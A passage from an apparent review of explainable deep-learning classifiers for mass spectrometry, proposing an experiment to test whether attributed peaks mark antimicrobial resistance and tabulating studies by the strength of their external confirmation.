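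A laboratory can test this in bacteria, though not in patients, by inserting a resistance gene into a susceptible strain and measuring the spectrum again. If the network's output changes to "resistant", the network is responding to something the gene does. If the output stays the same, the network has more likely learned to recognise strains, and the highlighted peaks shouldn't count as markers of resistance.

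### The studies by strength of confirmation

The table sorts the main studies by the strongest evidence each has from outside the classifier. The order is only a rough guide, because the kinds of evidence support different claims. The table includes three earlier studies for comparison and omits the search for candidates in animal tissue, which was meant to precede validation.

| Strongest confirmation | Study | How it scored the inputs | What the evidence leaves open |
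|---|---|---|---|
| None | Jensen and colleagues, ampullary cancer | integrated gradients | which molecules produce the peaks; confounders shared by all folds |
| Literature match | Behrmann and colleagues, lung tumours | sensitivity map | how much accuracy depends on the markers |
| Literature match | Xiong and colleagues, serum of cancer patients | Grad-CAM | whether the network uses the peaks as the map suggests; differences between hospitals |
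| Literature match | Deulofeu and colleagues, COVID-19 plasma | SHAP | whether the proteins indicate the virus or acute illness |
| Literature match | *An end-to-end deep learning method for mass spectrometry data analysis*, lung cancer serum | probably RISE | whether the network needs the highlighted metabolites |
| MS/MS identification | Kriegsmann and colleagues, lung tumours | ranking of picked peaks by a random forest | the identity of the peak at m/z 1406.7 |
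| Intervention on the sample | Chin and colleagues, toxin on membranes | input gradient, Grad-CAM and Grad-AM | why some bands that grow with the dose have negative scores |
| New site | Etmann and colleagues, breast and ovarian tumours | gradient times input, penalised in training | which molecules produce the peaks |
| New site, with lower performance | Weis and colleagues, resistant bacteria | Shapley values | whether the peaks mark resistance or strains |
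| New site | *End-To-End Deep Learning Explains Antimicrobial Resistance*, resistant bacteria | feature attribution | whether the peaks mark resistance or strains |
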